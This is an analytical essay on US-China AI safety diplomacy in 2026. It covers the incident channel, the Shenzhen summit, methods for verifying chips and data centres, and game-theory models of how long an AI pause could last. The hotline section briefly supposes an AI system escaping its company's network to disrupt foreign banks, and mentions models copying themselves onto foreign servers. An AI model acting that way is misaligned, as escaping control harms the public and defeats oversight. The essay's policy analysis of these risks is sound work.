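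The United States and China also hadn't settled what counts as an incident. It was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nearly two months later, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

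Chinese officials seem to have known that many details were missing. A negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and the specifics would have to wait for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") suggests that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. It argues that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. On this view, the channel would help reduce shared uncertainty as well as manage crises.

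### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

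Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. Xinhua's Chinese-language account doesn't mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump lists superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The only new joint commitment it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

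The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He called this one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

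This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment in 2024, whereas the public evidence for the 2026 one is mainly Bessent's description. Xinhua's account includes only a general remark by Xi about human control. The wording is also loose. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is "involved", and a government could decide that a swarm of drones defending a ship isn't a "major" action. Neither side has explained how human control would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

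It isn't clear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would take place, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn. On 24 November, five days after the summit, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the meeting as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. Officials may have met privately or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the dialogue. If they missed the date, they failed to keep one of the easiest promises in the September agreement.

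### Competition over chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had blacklisted several South-East Asian companies, including one linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Washington could see the controls as leverage, but Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead whatever the two countries agree about safety.

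Another dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is standard, but American companies such as OpenAI have accused DeepSeek of using it to copy their models.

This dispute affects what each side thinks it would gain from a limit. If copying explains most of China's progress, the United States could protect its lead by stopping the copying, and so has less reason to bargain that lead away. If Chinese companies would have caught up anyway, the lead is worth much less in a negotiation. American officials faced a similar question in 1946, when they had to guess how long their atomic monopoly would last.

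Trump's position is the more immediate obstacle. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His support for "minimum guardrails" is consistent with this if he means warnings and human control of weapons, which would cost American companies very little.

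### What the hotline and the navies could do without inspectors

Some commentators have compared the AI incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct cable link, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, which avoided hurried translation by the sender and gave the other side time to think before replying. Both sides encrypted messages with commercially available machines and random key tapes, so neither had to reveal its secret codes to the other.

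The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the aircraft were joining the war.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks and required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions with agreed codes. Each navy had to give advance notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. The two navies reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints. The meetings, which continued through the tense early 1980s, let officers settle disputes without involving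 their leaders.

Neither arrangement needed inspectors. The hotline limited nothing, so cheating would have gained almost nothing, and operators sent regular test messages to make sure it worked. At sea, the crew of a threatened ship could see and photograph a violation, and a navy that broke the rules could expect the same treatment in return.

| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | AI incident channel |
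|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let leaders explain themselves in a crisis | Prevent dangerous encounters between navies | Let each country warn the other about AI incidents |
| What the other side can see | Whether the link works | The behaviour of nearby ships and aircraft | Often nothing until the harm spreads |
| Main temptation | To mislead or not to answer | To harass the other navy | To hide a failure or a new capability |

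The AI channel resembles the hotline when an accident crosses a border. Suppose an American AI system escapes and disrupts Chinese banks. Without a warning, there is a 5% chance (all numbers here are invented) that China mistakes this for a deliberate attack and retaliates, causing the United States 100 units of harm. If a prompt warning cuts that chance to 1%, it prevents 4 units of harm on average, so sending it is worthwhile as long as the embarrassment and lost secrets cause less than 4 units of harm.

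Suppose instead that engineers stop the system before it leaves the company's network. China would never notice, so the United States would gain nothing by warning it, and even a slight disadvantage would be a reason to keep quiet. The channel is therefore most likely to carry news that the other side would soon have discovered anyway. Near misses are less likely to be reported, although both governments could learn a lot from them about how often AI systems escape control. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal for compulsory reporting addresses this problem, but enforcing it would require some way to find out who had hidden a failure.

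A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than either of these. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That definition was narrow enough for an officer to recognise such an incident, but "AI incident" could mean anything from a chatbot leaking private data to a model copying itself onto foreign servers. Officials may stop paying attention if they receive too many minor reports, though setting the reporting threshold too high may mean the first warning comes too late.

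A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The naval agreement supports this argument, since its annual meetings meant that officers already knew each other when something went wrong. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

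### Two scientific bodies, with limited American support

A warning system deals with accidents after they happen. To estimate the danger in advance, governments need scientists both sides believe, and two international bodies are trying to provide them.

The summit at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. About 30 countries, including China, have nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers have the final say, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Governments therefore can't veto the AI report's findings, but they can more easily disown them. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026.

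The report summarises research and doesn't recommend policies. In the first edition, experts' judgements of loss of control ranged from implausible to likely. The edition also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules and governments that wait for proof may act too late. A careful summary can show politicians that scientists disagree and why, but it can't provide an agreed probability because scientists don't have one.

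In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not government representatives, and no more than two can come from the same country. They must produce an annual assessment for a UN dialogue on AI governance. The assembly limited their work to civilian AI, so they can't assess the systems that worry rival militaries most.

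The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour and the United States voted against. The United States had already rejected centralised international control of AI, and it regarded the panel as UN overreach. Each country has two members on the panel, so American scientists can help write the assessment, but their government can cite its opposition to the panel as a reason to ignore it.

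The Group of Scientific Experts on nuclear testing had a narrower task than the AI bodies and, for most of its existence, included members from both superpowers. The AI bodies have to assess a technology that changes between editions of their reports, using evidence that companies often keep private. They could still help by agreeing on definitions and on tests whose results the United States and China would both accept.

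### What each side hopes to get

American supporters of the talks expect them to produce intelligence about China as well as improve safety. Former officials told Chow that the dialogue could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may help persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. The Soviet Union objected to arms inspectors because they could gather intelligence, and the AI talks raise the same concern even without inspections.

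Bessent described more cautious aims, which are to reduce shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while the competition continues. This approach makes sense if the main danger is an accident that looks like an attack. It does much less to prevent accidents that racing makes more likely, because each side would still have the same reasons to hurry.

Chinese commentators put more emphasis on making cooperation routine. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts and crisis arrangements suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship. Yuyuan Tantian's third goal is for China to take a full part in international discussions of AI and for more countries to have a voice. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.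 China would gain influence from broader institutions, while the United States would have more to lose from rules written by others because it has more of the leading companies.

Chinese leaders have also spoken about the danger more readily than Trump has. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can confidently drive fast unless the brakes work. Such remarks may be sincere, but they are weak evidence of sincerity by Kydd's test, because a country that was behind would want its rival to slow down even if it didn't fear the technology. Beijing would be more convincing if it accepted a disadvantage, such as by reporting its own companies' failures early.

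PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) notes that cooperation is difficult because each country sees the other as the problem. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. Each country could apply such rules to its own companies without trusting the other very much, if it thought the precautions were worth having anyway.

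## How limits on AI development could be checked

The agreements that the United States and China reached in 2026 set no limits, so they needed no inspectors. If the two countries capped the most powerful models, each would want to confirm that the other's declared AI work stayed within the cap and that the other wasn't doing undeclared work elsewhere.

Nearly every proposal for checking limits on AI development relies on hardware. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and enough electricity for a town, often for months. Inspectors can count the chips and buildings and measure the electricity.

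### Following the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. Huawei also designs AI chips, so a treaty would need records from Chinese factories too.

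Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. Even a known owner may not disclose where its chips are.

A registry could cover nearly every AI chip and still miss enough to train a powerful model. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Those chips are only about 2% of the world's total, but they would fill one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

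A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a suitable network would cost less than $1 million over several years. A chip that is switched off or in a warehouse doesn't reply, so a missing reply can only be a reason to investigate.

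Congress is considering a bill that would require companies to verify chip locations by such signals, by inspections or by company statements. The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of one member, the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, told him privately that the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

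Inspectors can also visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with sales records, though they need to check that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to fool inspectors. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) still rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but would save it for high-risk cases because it takes so much labour. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send in randomly chosen chips, a check that export inspectors don't use now.

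### Finding data centres from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can recognise a large data centre by its electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling fans. They can't see the chips inside, so they have to estimate its computing capacity. Epoch AI does this by combining satellite images with building permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. Its *Google Omaha* puts one site in Nebraska at 237 megawatts, with computing capacity equivalent to about 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

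Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. There are also many more of them. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

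Electricity records are similarly limited, because a small data centre is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. A large one draws a steady load day and night, which most businesses don't, though bitcoin mines do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

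### What a cap on training would miss

A treaty could limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four detailed proposals, which would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The level of the cap on computation determines what inspectors have to find. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. A site with 10,000 of them would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so anyone who wanted to exceed that cap sooner would need a larger site, which satellites could probably see. The same 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in three days, and 100 chips would reach it in under ten months.

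Better algorithms make any fixed cap on computing less useful, and inspectors can't count algorithms. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given training result has been falling by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁵ in three years. Rahman also finds that spreading training over many small sites weakens compute limits, although chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together could restore much of their effect.

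A developer can produce a more capable model without a large training run, by using distillation to copy a stronger model or by training an existing model further for a particular task. Ansari notes that current regulations in the United States, Britain and the European Union rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to detect either method. A model can also gain abilities when its owner lets it do more computing before it answers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of capability.

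The hardest thing to check is what a finished model can do. Researchers are trying to read models' internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept. Even if inspectors could prove that a country had obeyed a compute cap, neither government would know whether the models that country had built were safe. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between checking that a country follows a technical rule and working out whether the rule reduces the danger.

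### Proving compliance without showing the model

An inspector confirming that a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this transparency-security trade-off can prevent a deal even when detection is perfect.

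The simplest way to check a data centre while revealing less about it is joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors did much the same at missile factories during the Cold War. At data centres, they could also install their own cameras inside to make sure nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. This would prevent chips from disappearing, but it wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

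The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow continuous on-site checks of how declared data centres use their chips. The paper compares this to the inspection of American meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. The treaty body could also slow the connections between chips, to help inspectors tell whether a data centre is running an existing model or training a new one.

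Another approach is to check a sample of the training. At regular intervals, the developer would save a copy of the unfinished model and give inspectors only a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if any part of the copy changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors would later pick intervals at random and have them rerun to see whether the results matched. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

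The rerun has to happen somewhere both governments trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that can run such tests without exposing private information, using hardware and software that both governments have verified. Building one would be difficult because each government would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment.

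A successful rerun shows that the declared work was real, but the same chips might also have done other work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity, while much greater access reduced this to about 6%. Even 6% matters at a large site, since in a cluster of 100,000 chips it equals the work of 6,000.

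Recording the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster could provide better evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

Daley sets a demanding standard, called filterability, for all such systems. The inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of trusting them to ignore its secrets. Nobody knows whether this is possible against a determined government. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. A country that fears this will share less, which gives its rival more doubts and a reason to demand more access.

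### What is ready in 2026

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their approximate size | In use |
| Sales and factory records | Who owns most of the chips | In use, with large gaps |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and working | In use for export controls |
| Timed signals | Roughly where a working chip is | Possible within about a year |
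| Joint monitoring of gates | Chips entering or leaving a site | Possible within two years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
| Rerunning parts of the training | Whether declared work was real | Still in research |
| Power meters and network recorders | Whether other work took place | Still in research |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | No working prototype |

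Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari cites a longer timetable for meters built into chips. Developing them would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The estimates are compatible because Harack and colleagues would add monitoring equipment to data centres instead of waiting for new chips.

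Checking compliance with an agreement signed now would depend heavily on people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do it, and the three that need the least preparation are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Suppose 200 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, and no senior defector exposed it for about 15 years. Fear and loyalty can keep each person's chance of reporting far below 1%, and they affect everyone in a programme at once, so people's decisions are not fully independent.

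### Warning each other without a cap

The United States and China could agree to monitor AI development without agreeing to halt it. In the arrangement Daley considers, they would announce every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. They would forbid undeclared runs above that size but set no upper limit on the size of declared ones. Companies would keep records that show any tampering, and the joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if it found discrepancies.

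Under monitoring, each country would lose the chance to surprise its rival but gain protection from being surprised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret breakthrough benefits the country that makes it by 6 and harms its rival by 10, because the rival has to catch up in an emergency. A country that expects to make half of the breakthroughs gives up 3 on average and avoids a loss of 5, so it accepts monitoring. A country that expects to make 80% gives up 4.8 to avoid a loss of 2, so it refuses. With these numbers, a country refuses if it expects to make more than 62.5% of the breakthroughs. If each country is confident that it will make 70%, both refuse, even though they can't both be right.

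Reciprocal warning therefore suits rivals who are unsure which of them will lead, or who doubt that a small lead would last. It appeals much less to a country that expects a lead to become permanent. It also has to work quickly, because if inspectors discover a secret training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

This bargain addresses strategic uncertainty better than the danger of the technology. Two governments could announce every training run and still race towards a system that neither can control. In the racing model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a country that learns a rival is close is even tempted to cut corners on safety. The best argument for starting with this bargain is that governments could later use the same records and inspectors to verify a cap. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for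 AI arms control and favour similar confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits.

### Is AI too different from nuclear weapons?

Fujimoto and Benz think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful, but they summarise three objections that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison raised in 2023. First, private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Second, AI is digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical and need a large infrastructure. Third, AI changes so fast that it may have moved on before diplomats finish negotiating.

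The objection that private companies build AI is probably the weakest of these, because chemical weapons inspectors have visited private factories for decades. A more serious problem is that AI models can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but a copied model is already complete, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Inspectors who arrive after a model has been copied may therefore be too late to prevent its use.

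Defenders reply that training still depends on scarce chips, which governments can trace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would inspect only the largest clusters and protect trade secrets. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This is stronger evidence against export controls than against a treaty, because China has no reason to help the United States keep chips out of China, whereas under a treaty both governments would have promised to declare their chips.

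Critics are also right that AI has no agreed threshold for danger. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material matters. The proposed limits on AI training differ by as much as a factor of a thousand, so AI is still far from having such a figure.

The defenders' best historical argument is that nuclear inspectors also started with poor tools. In 1958, the experts studying how to verify a test ban had data from only one contained underground explosion. Until 1991 the IAEA mostly inspected sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Its members then agreed to stronger inspections. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors then found Iran in violation of its obligations. Ansari draws on this experience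 to argue that AI monitoring equipment does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as it reveals tampering.

But nuclear inspectors had more time to improve. The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades to prepare for the test ban, and Daley thinks AI can't wait that long. He suggests short rounds of joint testing, which scientists could begin unofficially, to find out what each method detects and what confidential information it exposes. The computing needed to train a given model may also shrink, whereas the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure for plutonium has stayed the same for decades. If that computing kept falling by two-thirds a year, the system that Harack and colleagues think would take five years to build would have to detect training runs less than a two-hundredth the size of today's.

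## How long a pause in AI development could hold

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI down together. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029, let AI advance at a controlled pace until 2035, and pause once it reaches the level of the best human experts. They spend five years learning how to keep more capable systems under control, then resume development in 2040.

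Under Plan A, each country would declare its chips, move them to data centres that the other could audit, and make its research public. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the plan, gives the group's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies that outsiders could find about 95%, and inspectors working with both governments should find more.

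Plan A's supporters don't expect a pause to last indefinitely. Governments might abandon it, as they abandoned several nuclear treaties. Hardware also keeps improving, so a university laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous model. And a country could make slow progress on hidden chips, though the group estimates that a secret programme with 1.5% of a country's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group still has "substantial uncertainty" about such programmes, according to *additional research for plan a*.

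If the estimate is right, a five-year pause looks safe. Gan's November 2026 model of AI pauses gives a less reassuring result, based on how soon a cheating country could overtake a rival that was still complying.

### Why cheating gets faster during a pause

In Gan's model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of progress, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

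If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it relies partly on learning from the leader and has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. If the gap starts at 100 points, the follower initially closes about 13 points a month, with 10.6 (81%) coming from the leader's ideas and 2.4 from its own research. With 10 points left, copying closes only about one point a month, so the follower has to do most of the remaining work itself.

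Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly resumes a year later. The gap is still 100 points, but the follower's research capacity has doubled, so its own work closes nearly 5 points a month at first. If it waits two years, its work initially closes nearly 10 points a month. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader has roughly that long to discover the breach and respond, a period known as the response window.

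Kokotajlo describes the same problem in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the two countries were a year away from superintelligence when they made a deal in 2029, and the deal collapsed in 2033, the compute built in the meantime might let them reach it in a month.

### What monitoring is worth to each side

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would keep such an agreement and pay to monitor it. Each faces these outcomes, with values that Gan chose for illustration:

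| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In this model, a pause in AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there is no monitoring. With monitoring, a country that catches its rival's violation in time can restart development and get a payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6, which makes its threat to restart believable.

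Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitors would detect a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is *e*^(−*mw*). Compared with racing, a cheat gains 2.2 if the monitors miss it and nothing if they catch it, while a country that complies gains 1.5. Complying is therefore at least as good when

*e*^(−*mw*) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5

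The monitors can miss up to 68% of secret programmes and still deter them, because a country loses so much if it is caught. After taking logarithms, the condition becomes *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032 per month, or one detection every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Because a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 detections a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs is no more than the countries will pay for:

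0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27

The window must be at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time drops to that level 18.9 months into the pause. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause.

The general rule is ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*, where *T* is the value of a successful breakout, *C* is the value of joint restraint, *R* is the value of a race, and *η* is the cost of one unit of monitoring. A larger gain from cooperating, *C* − *R*, makes cheating less tempting and gives the countries more to spend on preventing it.

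### Nineteen months against five years

| Assumption | Shortest workable catch-up time | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | It can't begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
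| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | Month 10.9 |

In matched safety research, the follower does as much research as the leader, and each side can verify this. Gan estimates that this research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third, which makes the pause more valuable to both sides.

The figure of 31.8 months depends on Gan's assumption that the pause is planned to last 36 months. The model stops applying after month 31.8, because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Extending the same equations to a longer pause suggests that halving the cost of monitoring would keep an agreement going for about three years.

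None of these cases reaches the 60 months that Plan A needs. By the same calculation, a follower near the end of a five-year pause could catch up in just over a month, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's base figure for the agreement to last.

The agreement is also more fragile when the rivals are closer. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the base cost no agreement could begin. If the countries are equal in both compute and capability, a country that cheats moves ahead at once, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead would be decisive, but it can't begin if six months would be enough.

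Equal rivals can trade concessions more easily than unequal ones but have less time to react if one of them cheats, which complicates the lesson of the Baruch Plan.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figures in months are less precise than they look. The four payoffs depend on the values placed on survival and on strategic control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The rule is more useful than the dates because it shows what would make an agreement last longer.

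Gan also assumes the level of danger, using the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed for 18 months, from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, the risk is 80% with two countries racing, and a two-year joint pause cuts it to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after the same pause is still 79%.

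The 18.9-month figure comes from a game with milder risks of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. When Gan substitutes the scenario's own risks, racing is so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused. Its rival knows this, so monitoring doesn't deter cheating. The threat to resume racing becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Lowering the 75% figure to 25% makes the threat believable from the start, but the pause is then worth so much less that the agreement lasts about three days. Governments that don't know the danger therefore can't assume that a higher risk estimate will make a pause easier to sustain.

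Gan counts the money and effort of monitoring but not the secrets it might expose, which Coe and Vaynman thought were the main obstacle to arms control. In the base case, no agreement could begin if monitoring cost about 74% more, so exposed secrets that governments valued at three-quarters of the cost of inspections would alone rule out a pause.

Deterrence is also a low standard, because a country that cheated at the start would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. A nervous government might not accept that risk. Reducing the chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

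Other assumptions may make the model too pessimistic about Plan A. In Gan's model, a cheating country can use the compute that accumulates during the pause. Under Plan A, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to audited data centres, so a secret programme would have to rely mostly on chips hidden at the start, and catch-up time would fall much more slowly. A country could instead divert its audited data centres, but Plan A would publish their activity logs as the work happened, so others should notice quickly if they understood the logs.

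The two estimates also differ in what a cheat has to achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that a small secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while the follower in Gan's model needs only to overtake a rival that has paused. Even if that follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds, the leader restarts on schedule after three years and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Overtaking the leader therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. The two timelines also can't be compared directly, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, well below the level at which Plan A would stop.

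### Destroying the compute or never building it

Plan A addresses the build-up of compute by letting each country disable the data centres that the other builds after the deal, which Kokotajlo calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips might need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. Alternatively, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's sites with less risk of a wider war.

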